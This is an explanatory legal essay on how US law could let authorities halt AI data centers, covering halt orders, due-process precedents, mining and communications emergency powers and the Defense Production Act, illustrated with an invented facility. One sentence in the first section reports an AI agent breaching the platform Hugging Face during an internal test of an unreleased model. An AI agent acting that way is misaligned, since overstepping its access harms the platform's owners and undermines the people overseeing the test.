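# Ordering a licensed AI computing facility to stop: legal authority, triggers and safeguards

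## What it means to order a computing facility to stop

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop all or part of an operation. It takes effect before any full hearing on whether the authority is right. Governments have used such orders against spoiled food, nuclear plants and banks. Legislators and researchers now propose similar powers over artificial intelligence, including the large data centers where companies train and run the most capable AI systems.

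Some of the proposals assume a licensed compute facility, a proposed category of large AI data center that could run only under a government license. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes one plan that comes close to this, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024), which would tie licenses to the amount of computing used in AI work.

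### The facility and the parties in it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and lawmakers often define it by the amount of computing used to train it. Training means feeding the model data and adjusting its internal numbers step by step, on tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. In post-training, a later and usually shorter phase, the developer shapes how the model behaves. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. A cluster is a group of chips on a fast shared network that can work on one job. A frontier computing facility is a site with at least one very large cluster and the power and cooling to run it.

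The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced but that never became law, defines a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A "covered" model is one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the smallest covered site would hold roughly 100,000 of them. At its theoretical maximum, that site would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. No real site sustains that speed, but even at a third of it, the training run would take about five weeks and would finish before a three-month hearing that began at the same time.

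Several parties share an AI computing facility. A property company may own the land and the building. A cloud operator installs chips, or hosts chips that other companies own, and rents out computing time. An AI developer rents a cluster to train its models or serve them to the public. Customers pay for the developer's models or rent computing time themselves, and an electric utility supplies the power. The U.S. Senate bill gave several of these parties separate duties. Data center owners had to report their sites, cloud providers had to check the identity of foreign customers, and developers had to test and secure their models. The bill gave the utility no duties. One company can fill several of these roles, which makes an order easier to serve.

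An invented site, Tarn Valley, somewhere in the United States, can stand for the general case. A real-estate firm owns the building. A cloud operator leases it and runs 150,000 H100-class chips there in three clusters:

- The North cluster, with 100,000 chips, is on day 41 of a ninety-day training run for an AI developer.
- The South cluster, with 30,000 chips, serves the same developer's current model to the public. One paying customer is a hospital group whose staff use the model to summarize patient records.
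- The East cluster, with 20,000 chips, has some forty tenants who have nothing to do with the developer, among them a university group that forecasts the weather.

The utility supplies about 200 megawatts under a long-term contract, and the operator pays for most of that power even if it goes unused.

### Four things an authority could stop

An order to close the whole of Tarn Valley is the easiest to carry out and check, since an inspector could confirm the shutdown from the electricity meter. The operator powers down the halls or, as a last resort, the utility cuts the supply. But the hospital loses its summaries, the university loses its forecasts, and the utility has to cope with a sudden 200-megawatt drop in demand.

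An order against the North cluster alone would spare those tenants. The operator can cut power to the racks or disconnect the network that joins them without the developer's help. But developers regularly save copies of a model in training, known as checkpoints, and with a recent one the developer could resume training at another company's site. A US export rule of November 2026 already addresses computing spread over several places. It counts data centers as one if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

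An order to stop one training run would apply wherever the run was moved. The developer would stop the job and save a checkpoint, and could then use the chips for something else. Someone would have to decide whether the run includes post-training of the same model, or a fresh start with slightly different settings. Someone would also have to verify that the run had stopped, and some tools for this are much closer to ready than others. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute graded tools for restricting AI work by readiness. They saw no technological hurdle to controls at the level of the data center, such as switches that disable chips. They gave software monitoring of AI tasks, and controls built into the chips themselves, their lowest grade, which is for measures that lack even working prototypes. The grades date from July 2025, and Barnett and colleagues call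 them preliminary. If the grades still hold, an authority could impose a broad stop on an unwilling developer, but would have to rely on the developer's cooperation for a narrow one.

The narrowest order would end public access to one model. At Tarn Valley, the developer would switch off the service that runs on the South cluster. The weights, the file of numbers that make up the model, would stay where they are, and the developer's own staff could still use them. The US order of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models offline, comes closest to this type. Such an order would not affect an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an AI agent's breach of the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. An order that stopped only training could also fall short. Barnett and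 colleagues point out that once a dangerous system exists, limits on training matter less and governments have to address inference, the running of a trained model.

Any of these stops could also be partial. The sponsors of one 2026 bill want developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

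### Halt orders, revocations, fines and injunctions

A US agency can use only the powers that statutes (laws passed by a legislature) give it. The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* is the general statute on how federal agencies act. It defines an "order" as an agency's final disposition of a matter other than making a rule. An order typically settles a particular case, while a rule usually governs future cases. An emergency halt is often provisional, so it may not be an "order" in that strict sense. It would still be a "sanction", which includes any prohibition affecting a person's freedom, and would therefore fall under "agency action", the Act's broadest category.

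The same definition of "sanction" lists fines separately from the revocation or suspension of a license, and they have different effects. Revocation takes away a permission that the holder then has to win back, whereas a halt order stops the activity for a time and leaves the permission in place. In a licensed industry, an agency can get much the same result as a halt order by suspending the license at once. Tarn Valley has no such license, so an agency that wanted to halt work there would need some other power.

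A fine leaves the machines running. Legislators often attach one to a prohibition, and its size then decides how much the prohibition is worth. The U.S. Senate bill had a ceiling of $1 million a day. Suppose the North cluster rents for two dollars per chip per hour. The developer is then paying $4.8 million a day for it already, and might treat the fine as a surcharge. (The same bill did threaten prison, up to ten years, for anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model.)

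An injunction is a court order requiring a person to do something or refrain from it. Under the Senate bill, the Attorney General could have asked a federal district court for one. A judge can act within hours if the case is urgent enough, but the government has to persuade the judge before anything stops. With a halt order, the agency makes the decision and the operator stops, and a court becomes involved only if somebody sues.

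### After the order arrives

Suppose an agency orders the North cluster to stop, and the order has immediate effectiveness, meaning it binds from the moment the operator receives it, even while the operator or the developer challenges it. They will first want a hearing, a chance to present evidence and answer the agency's case before someone with authority to decide. A hearing can look like a trial, with witnesses under oath, or it can be little more than an exchange of papers.

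Much then depends on which side has the burden of proof, because that side must persuade the decision-maker and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Either the agency must show that the training run is dangerous, or the developer must show that it is safe. When the science is too young for either side to show much, who has the burden may decide the case. In the U.S. Code, section 556 of the Administrative Procedure Act covers hearings and the burden of proof, and section 558 covers the suspension and revocation of licenses.

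The next stage is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency kept within its statute, followed the required procedure and had adequate grounds. The court does not usually decide the whole matter afresh. The review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act state general principles and leave most of the procedural detail to other statutes and to court rules, as the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) explained soon after the Act passed. Drafters of a halt power should therefore expect to specify which court hears a challenge and how quickly.

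While the case runs, the developer can ask for a stay, which suspends the order's effect until the court rules. Section 705 of the Act (*Relief pending review*, U.S. Code, 2009) lets an agency postpone its own action when it finds that justice so requires, and lets a reviewing court do so to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court explained that an injunction is directed at a person's conduct, whereas a stay can work by making an order temporarily unenforceable. *The Administrative Procedure Act's Stay Provision*, an essay in the George Washington Law Review, draws the same contrast for section 705. If a court stayed the Monday order on Wednesday, the North cluster could restart that afternoon, although the agency might still win the case.

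### Six questions for whoever drafts the power

A law that creates a halt power has to specify who can order a halt, what they must find first, what has to stop, how soon someone reviews the decision, how the halt ends, and who pays. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill is useful for practicing on these questions, although it provided for a review that could lead to a ban on releasing a model, not for a halt order.

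A new Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety could stop a model's deployment, meaning access outside the developer's custody, only after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. These grounds did not cover a model that evaded its developer's control in some other way. Because the power applied only to deployment, the training run on the North cluster at Tarn Valley could have continued. The building's owner would only have had to report its own name and the location.

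The bill's review process was slow for an emergency. The first examination could take 90 days. A developer that lost was entitled to an explanation and could ask for a second examination, which could take another 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days as well. A successful challenge would end the ban, but the ban had no expiry date and the bill had no rescission criteria (stated conditions on which an authority must lift its order). The bill also did not cover compensation, so the developer would have borne the loss unless another law provided otherwise.

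It is harder to decide who pays for a stop when several parties share a building. If an order halts only the North cluster, the developer loses time and perhaps the rent it has already paid. If its contract excuses it from paying while the chips are idle, the operator loses that rent but still owes money to the building's owner and the utility. If the order halts the whole site, forty tenants who did nothing wrong also lose their computing. Contracts will distribute much of this loss before any court or legislature does. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a law-firm advisory on export controls, already points data-center operators to contract terms to absorb changes in regulation.

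### The law in December 2026

The US federal government does not appear to license frontier computing facilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum describing the law of early 2024, concludes that existing powers could not support a full tracking and licensing system, and that a robust one would almost certainly need new legislation. Congress does not seem to have passed any since. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (November 18, 2026) treats frontier-model rules and mandatory kill switches as bills and ideas for the next Congress. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

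The export rule that the Commerce Department released on November 16, 2026 is the rule most easily mistaken for a facility license. According to Katten, a supplier needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is low, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a license if they want to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule can therefore force a data center to stop serving particular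 customers, but the trigger is who those customers are. Tarn Valley could train any model for an American developer without such a license.

More direct powers are still only proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, was still in committee on November 26, Broadband Breakfast reported. At the start of December, one of the two authors of the FRONTIER Act, another bill on oversight of frontier AI, was rewriting it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress, would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has its rules in place. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders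 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This requirement would license models, but it leaves open whether the computing facility would also need a license.

The position is less certain in the rest of the world. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over models on the market, which differs from licensing the sites where developers train them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, a small outlet. That would be a reporting duty rather than a license. Many countries require permits for a data center's land, power or telecommunications. It remains unverified whether any of them also requires a license because of the frontier AI work done inside, and finding out would take a country-by-country survey of national law.

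## 1908 to 1981: how courts came to allow stopping first and hearing later

The US Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to take a person's property without "due process of law". The U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association, Inc.* (1981) that this ordinarily requires some kind of hearing before the loss. The same opinion lists many earlier cases in which officials acted first because waiting would have been dangerous. This exception began with cases about food, and an order to halt an AI computing facility before a hearing would have to fit within it.

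### Spoiled poultry and a harmless vitamin

On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded forty-seven barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food at once and did not provide for a hearing. The warehouse company refused, insisting that the poultry was sound. The inspectors then stopped all business at the warehouse, which held about $2 million worth of goods, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out.

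In the U.S. Supreme Court case *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage, leaving plenty of time for a hearing. The Court replied that someone might remove the food from the warehouse in the meantime, and that a guard would cost money and might not prevent this. If a legislature could reasonably think the danger too pressing for a prior hearing, the courts would not overrule its judgment.

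The owner would still get a hearing, but in a later lawsuit for damages. The inspectors' finding would not be binding in that suit, and they would lose unless they persuaded a jury that the poultry had been unfit to eat. The Court upheld the ordinance largely because the owner could bring this later suit.

The Court was much more critical of the closure of the rest of the warehouse, which seemed to it "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". This was a remark and not a ruling, because the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point. It still makes closing a whole data center because of one customer harder to justify. At Tarn Valley, the training run on the North cluster is like the barrels, and the East cluster's forty tenants are like the other people with goods in the warehouse.

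The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), which concerned a product that nobody called dangerous. Between September and December 1948, the federal government made eleven seizures of Nutrilite, a food supplement of alfalfa, watercress, parsley, vitamins and minerals. Officials objected to the sales booklet, an early version of which had credited Nutrilite with curing or greatly helping ailments from ulcers to deafness. The statute allowed multiple seizures if an official found, without a hearing, probable cause to believe that the labeling would harm buyers by misleading them.

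The distributor said that its seized stock would lose its potency and its business would fail before any judgment, according to *Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc., v. Oscar R. Ewing*, the FDA's record of the litigation. A three-judge trial court agreed and barred the seizures.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Douglas conceded that multiple seizures could do a business irreparable damage, but noted that an indictment could too, and a grand jury returns one without hearing the accused. Where only property was at stake, he wrote, a hearing "at some stage" was enough, and the distributor could have a full hearing in the court case that each seizure opened. He also thought that pausing the seizures until a trial court had heard the case would deny the public the quick protection Congress intended. The lower courts' orders had blocked new seizures for more than sixteen months, from March 1949 to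 July 1950 by the FDA's dates.

Justice Jackson dissented. The trial court had found that the government spread its cases around the country to harass the distributor and injure its business before trial. The majority did not overturn or address that finding. Justice Frankfurter, also dissenting, accepted that Congress could authorize the seizures but thought the distributor should be able to prove in court that officials had abused the power.

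*Ewing* supports an agency's halt order less directly than its broad language suggests. In that case, the agency could only recommend a seizure. The Attorney General decided whether to go ahead and had to file a court case to do it. An agency that could stop the North cluster on its own authority would face neither check.

### The three Mathews factors at Tarn Valley

The modern test comes from a dispute over a disability pension. In 1972 a state agency concluded that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons and invited a written reply, and then the federal government ended his payments. Eldridge wanted a hearing with live evidence before the money stopped. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that courts should generally weigh three factors:

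- the private interest that the official action will affect
- the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards
- the government's interest, including the function involved and the cost and administrative burden of the extra procedure

Eldridge lost. A final decision after a hearing could take more than a year, which Powell admitted might be a real hardship. But the benefits did not depend on financial need, and a claimant who won would receive back pay. The decision to stop benefits rested mostly on medical reports, and doctors can explain their findings well enough in writing. The parties' estimates of the share of decisions reversed on appeal ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on what they counted, and Powell treated the figures as relevant but not controlling. Hearings for everyone would also have been expensive,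 since nearly all claimants would ask for one if their payments continued until it was held.

Mathews v. Eldridge was not an emergency case, and Eldridge got to answer before the payments stopped, so the decision cannot be read as permission to skip all contact with the person affected.

Suppose an agency with a halt power from Congress orders the North cluster to stop on day 41 of its ninety-day run. The developer's interest is large. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier, it would pay $24 million for five idle days and $144 million for thirty. It would keep its checkpoints, but even if it won its case, it may have no equivalent of the back pay Eldridge could count on if he won his. A competitor may also release a model first, which no court can reverse.

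The risk of a mistake depends on the reason for the order. If the agency says the run has exceeded a computing limit, the operator's logs could nearly settle the matter, much as an X-ray might in a disability case. If the agency says the model is acquiring a dangerous ability, experts may disagree about what the tests mean, and the developer probably knows more about the model than anyone in government. In that case, an hour's phone call before the order could catch an obvious error with little downside.

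The government's case for stopping first is that a full hearing could outlast the 49 days left in the run, and that advance notice would give an unwilling developer time to move a checkpoint elsewhere. The Court saw the same problem with leaving the poultry in the warehouse.

A court would probably accept a short halt of the North cluster without a trial-type hearing beforehand, as long as one followed within days. An order to close all of Tarn Valley would be harder to defend, because it would impose losses on forty tenants and, if the North cluster can be stopped separately, add very little safety. Continuing a halt without a hearing would also become harder to defend. By day thirty the agency would have had a month to hold one, so it could no longer plead urgency.

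### A licensee's second chance

Congress has given license holders more protection than the Constitution requires. Under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must do two things before it begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a license. It must tell the licensee in writing what facts or conduct may justify the step, and it must give the licensee an opportunity to show that it complies with the law or to start complying.

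The agency can skip the warning if the violation was willful, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, repeats both exceptions in its rule for licenses to hold nuclear materials.

Suppose Tarn Valley had a license that required staff to watch the clusters overnight. If a scheduling error left one shift uncovered, the agency would normally send the operator a letter and allow it time to fix the problem. If the operator knowingly left the desk empty for a month to save on wages, it would lose the right to that warning even if nothing had gone wrong. If the desk was empty by accident while intruders were copying a model, the agency could cite safety as grounds for skipping the warning.

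"Interest" is the loosest term in the exception. Section 558(c) does not define it, and an agency could try to include economic or diplomatic concerns. But either exception removes only the warning and the second chance. The agency still needs another statute that gives it the power to suspend, and must hold any hearing that other law requires. Section 558(c) would not protect the developer if only the operator held the license.

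### Closing a mine on the spot

Mining law lets federal inspectors issue something very close to a halt order. Under *30 USC 817*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine determines how far it extends and orders the operator to withdraw people from that area. A few may stay, including officials whose duties take them there. The order lasts until an inspector determines that both the danger and the conditions that caused it are gone. For some conditions that are not yet an imminent danger and that existing technology cannot fix, section 817(b) provides a slower process that begins with a notice to the operator.

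An operator can challenge a withdrawal order before an independent review commission, which must expedite the case. The court that reviews the commission's decisions can usually grant temporary relief while it considers a case, but the U.S. Code bars it from doing so for imminent-danger orders.

The main limit on the inspector is therefore the meaning of "imminent". At the Cottonwood Mine, the government issued a withdrawal order after tests showed that drivers of large diesel scoops had serious blind spots. The commission overturned the order in 1991, according to a summary of the case, *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R*. It held that a risk of death or serious injury must be impending, and that a hazard that might cause a bad accident someday is not enough. It would be hard to show that many of the feared harms from AI training meet that standard, since a model in training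 may become dangerous only months later, when somebody uses it.

Workplace safety inspectors, unlike mine inspectors, cannot order a site to close. Under section 662 of title 29, part of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds an imminent danger informs the workers and the employer and recommends that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. A judge can issue the order without first notifying the employer, but it can then last no more than five days. At Tarn Valley, an inspector with mining powers could stop the North cluster immediately, while one with workplace powers would have to warn the staff and wait for a government lawyer to get a court order.

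The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, which reached the Supreme Court in *Hodel*, falls between the two. Congress was thinking of Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a coal-waste dam collapsed in 1972, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. The Secretary of the Interior must order all or part of an operation to stop immediately if an inspection finds that the operator has violated its permit or the Act, and that the violation creates an immediate danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. For lesser violations, the operator first gets a deadline to fix the problem.

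An operator that receives a cessation order can ask the Secretary for temporary relief, and the Secretary must answer within five days. If the Secretary refuses, the operator can go to court. The order expires after thirty days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site.

Virginia coal producers challenged this scheme, and a federal trial court sided with them. The court thought the criteria were too subjective, and pointed to one company that had suffered significant losses under three orders before getting them overturned on appeal. It also said the Secretary should have 24 hours, not five days, to answer a request for relief.

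The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on both points. Part of the statutory test is whether a rational person would accept exposure to the danger during the repair. Justice Marshall found this at least as specific as standards the Court had already upheld, such as "unsafe or unfit to manage" a savings and loan association. In his view, the three successful appeals showed that the review process worked. He allowed that a pattern of abuse in an agency's record might change the result, but found three mistaken orders far too few to show one.

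### When the money is gone before the hearing

A developer could object that this later review is worth little. If the halt costs $4.8 million a day, a favorable ruling in the sixth week comes after most of the harm. The companies in the older cases made similar complaints. The Chicago warehouse's lawyers argued that destroying the poultry would also destroy the only proof that it was wholesome, so the promised lawsuit would fail. Even the majority in *Mathews* recognized, in a passage on jurisdiction that FindLaw reproduces, that the claim to an earlier hearing assumes a later one cannot give full relief.

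The argument about lost evidence is weaker for computing than it was for poultry. The checkpoint, the logs and the chips still exist after a halt. An order can also require the operator and the developer to preserve them, so the developer should be able to prove it if the agency was wrong.

The financial argument is stronger. Later review can end a loss early or provide compensation for it. The warehouse company could sue for damages and Eldridge could recover back pay, while the mine operators could get a decision within five days, and the order against them could lapse after thirty. A halt statute with no compensation and no deadline for review would lack both protections, so its defenders could not rely on these cases alone. A small developer with a single rented cluster might not survive a month's delay, though a large one might.

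Courts have nonetheless accepted some losses that nobody will repair, because waiting can also cause irreparable harm. A later hearing would not help people downstream of a failed dam, for example. This reasoning is only as strong as the evidence that the danger is near, and it is weakest where the agency could have quickly called the developer before ordering the stop without giving anyone time to move the model.

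Drafters should not assume that the five-day wait upheld in *Hodel* would survive every challenge. The coal producers challenged the statute as written and offered no evidence that the wait had harmed a particular operator or that officials could respond faster. A data-center operator might be able to show both, since it would lose money each day it was stopped and an agency could examine much of the evidence remotely.

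## 1934 to 2026: emergency powers over communications, industry and electricity

The food and mine inspectors had statutes that set out when they could stop a business. An official who wanted to halt the North cluster at Tarn Valley this week would have to use a power that Congress or a state created for some other emergency. Several of these powers allow very fast action without a hearing. Their weakness is that they are triggered by wars, shortages, foreign threats and failing power grids.

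### Closing a station under the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now codified as *War powers of President* in section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, gives the President emergency control over radio and wire networks. The radio law of 1912 had already put a condition in station licenses that let the President close the station in war, public peril or disaster, with just compensation, according to the historical notes in the Code.

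In wartime, subsections (a) and (b) let the President give urgent messages priority on the carriers' networks and use the armed forces against people who obstruct communications, but neither subsection lets the President shut anything down.

Subsection (c) covers radio and has a wide trigger. The President must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality. If he then deems it necessary for national security or defense, he can close any radio station and remove its equipment, or hand the station to a government department, which requires just compensation to the owners.

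The same subsection also covers devices other than radio stations if they can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this language in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers might find their targets by following radio signals. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI, but it doubts that courts would agree. Chips do emit a little radio energy, but a pilot probably couldn't navigate by it.

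Subsection (d) covers wire, which matters more for a data center, and its trigger is narrower. The President must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A disaster, an ordinary national emergency or even actual fighting is not enough without that proclamation. The U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* then lets him close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. Subsection (d) does not expressly require any link between the war and the facility he closes. In 2026, with the United States in a conflict with Iran, a President could probably find grounds for the proclamation, but he would still have to explain why national security and defense required him to stop a training run.

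The powers under the two subsections also end differently. Subsection (c) sets no end date for a closure, although a national emergency lapses after a year under a separate statute unless the President renews it. The power under subsection (d) ends six months after the war or threat of war, or earlier if Congress chooses. When a war ends is partly a legal question. The U.S. Code records that Congress fixed July 25, 1947 as the end date for the Second World War, almost two years after Japan surrendered.

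Congress might also have trouble ending the power early. Subsection (d) lets it do so by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the President does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Congress may therefore need to pass an ordinary law, which the President could veto.

A 2012 executive order lets the director of the White House science office exercise these powers once the President has made the necessary proclamations and findings. The section does not provide for a hearing. A person who willfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000, although general sentencing law may now allow larger fines. For a frontier developer, the prison term would be a more serious threat than the fines.

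### Whether a data center is a station for wire communication

The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* originally defined "wire communication" as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition also included the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", such as the receipt, forwarding and delivery of communications.

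A government lawyer could apply this almost word for word to the South cluster, where the hospital's request arrives by cable and the model's written summary goes back the same way. More boldly, the lawyer could argue that every chip in the North cluster is a point of origin and reception, because the chips exchange signals over cables throughout the training run and the run would fail without them.

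The developer would reply that the equipment in a telephone exchange exists to carry messages, whereas the cables in the North cluster exist to serve a calculation. If a cable between two chips were enough to make the cluster a wire station, an office computer connected to a printer would be one too, and the President could close almost any business in the country by proclaiming a threat of war. Subsection (d) also refers to rules that the FCC, the federal communications regulator, has prescribed for the facilities it covers, and the FCC does not prescribe rules for training runs.

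The developer could cite *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). The FCC had required television receivers to recognize an anti-copying signal, relying on similar language about apparatus incidental to transmission. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the FCC's general authority did not cover what equipment did after a transmission ended. But the case concerned an agency acting in peacetime, and a court might read the same words more broadly for a President during a war.

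The developer probably has the better argument about the chips. The government has a good argument about the fiber links and routers that connect Tarn Valley to the outside world, since these carry communications. Closing them would cut off the South cluster's customers and the East cluster's forty tenants, but the North cluster could keep training if its data was already on site. Section 706 is therefore better suited to ending public access to a model than to stopping training.

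### From Pearl Harbor to the "kill switch"

The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum states that nobody has used subsection (c). This seems to overlook Executive Order 8964, which President Roosevelt issued on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The order covered the use and control of radio stations and the priority of communications, and stayed in force until February 1947. The FCC ordered amateur radio operators off the air in the same week that Roosevelt issued the order.

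Congress had not yet given Roosevelt the same control over wires. According to a committee report in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set, President Wilson had received authority over wire and radio systems during the First World War, but it was no longer in force. Congress added the wire powers in January 1942, and the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* lists further amendments in 1947 and 1951. No President appears to have used section 706 to close a communications facility since the Second World War.

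The section became controversial again in June 2010, when Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the President declare a national cyber emergency. A new federal office could then have ordered the owners of critical infrastructure to take emergency measures for thirty days at a time, using the least disruptive means feasible. Critics called this an internet "kill switch" and feared that a President could use vague language about emergencies to cut off lawful speech.

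The sponsors answered that the President already had a kill switch in section 706, and that their bill would replace a blunt wartime power with a more limited one. Section 706 was old and broad, as they said, but the bill did not repeal it. The bill's powers would also have been easier to trigger than those in subsection (d), because a cyber emergency need not involve a threat of war. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests. The sponsors introduced a revised bill the next month, which declared that no federal official had authority to shut down the internet. Neither version became law.

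### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The government had a working procedure for shutting down mobile phone networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, US authorities cut phone service in several New York tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. They had not warned the carriers, which caused confusion. In 2006 a federal communications body adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 to make future shutdowns more orderly.

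A 2007 report by the President's telecommunications advisory committee outlined the steps for shutting down service. A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee or the Department of Homeland Security's operations center decides that a shutdown is needed. The department's national coordinating center for communications asks the requester a series of questions to test whether the shutdown is necessary. It then authenticates the request and notifies the carriers in the area. A similar process restores service when the danger is over.

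The department has described the procedure as voluntary, so it is a protocol for cooperation with the carriers and leaves open what law would compel a carrier that refused. The procedure also answers a question that any AI halt order would raise, which is how the night staff at Tarn Valley could tell a genuine order from a hoax. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could do a great deal of damage by faking an order over the phone.

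Almost everything else about the procedure is secret. In August 2011, San Francisco's transit agency, BART, switched off phone service in some of its stations to hinder a protest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wanted to know what rules governed such decisions, and in July 2012 it requested the text of the procedure and the list of questions under the Freedom of Information Act. The department first said it had no such record. After EPIC appealed, the department found the document and withheld nearly all of it.

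EPIC sued and won in the trial court in November 2013. The dispute was over an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "any individual". The trial judge thought the department had to identify the people at risk with some specificity. In *EPIC v. DHS* (2015), the appeals court disagreed. It accepted that a bomber who knew the protocol might be able to defeat a shutdown, and that the people near an unexploded bomb were individuals even if nobody could name them in advance. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether the department could release parts of the document. In January 2016, the Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal.

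No court in that litigation decided whether the shutdowns themselves would be lawful. It is also unverified whether officials have used the procedure since 2006. Drafters of an AI halt power could keep the authentication codes secret and still publish the criteria for a halt. Operators can't contest criteria they have never seen, and the public can't judge whether officials followed them.

### The Defense Production Act

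The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more flexible than section 706 and needs no proclamation of war. Title I lets the President require companies to put certain contracts ahead of all others, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities", when he considers this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" several times. According to the Institute for Law & AI, official guidance treats cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and catastrophic disasters as emergencies that these powers can address.

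The government could use the priorities power to displace a training run by giving the chips other work. The Department of Defense could place a priority-rated order for time on 100,000 chips at Tarn Valley, and the operator would have to serve it before the developer. The Act also protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with it, so the developer could not easily sue the operator for breach of contract. At the price assumed earlier, occupying the North cluster for the remaining 49 days of the run would cost the government about $235 million. The government would also need a real defense job to run there, and the developer could still resume the training run elsewhere.

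The allocations power comes closer to a halt order. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a "directive" can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. That wording alone would cover the North cluster, but the regulations generally reserve allocations for cases where supply is too short to meet defense needs through priority orders, or where those orders would severely disrupt the normal economy. A government that stopped a run because the model was dangerous would have no shortage to cite. It might claim that it was conserving scarce chips, but the developer would object that the order left them idle.

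President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Critics objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI found this objection to the reporting requirement legally dubious. The objection has more force against an order to halt, because a halt would restrict production and a reporting duty does not.

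Presidents have used the Defense Production Act mostly to increase production. Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and companies had to make masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. In October 2026, President Trump invoked it to finance oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026).

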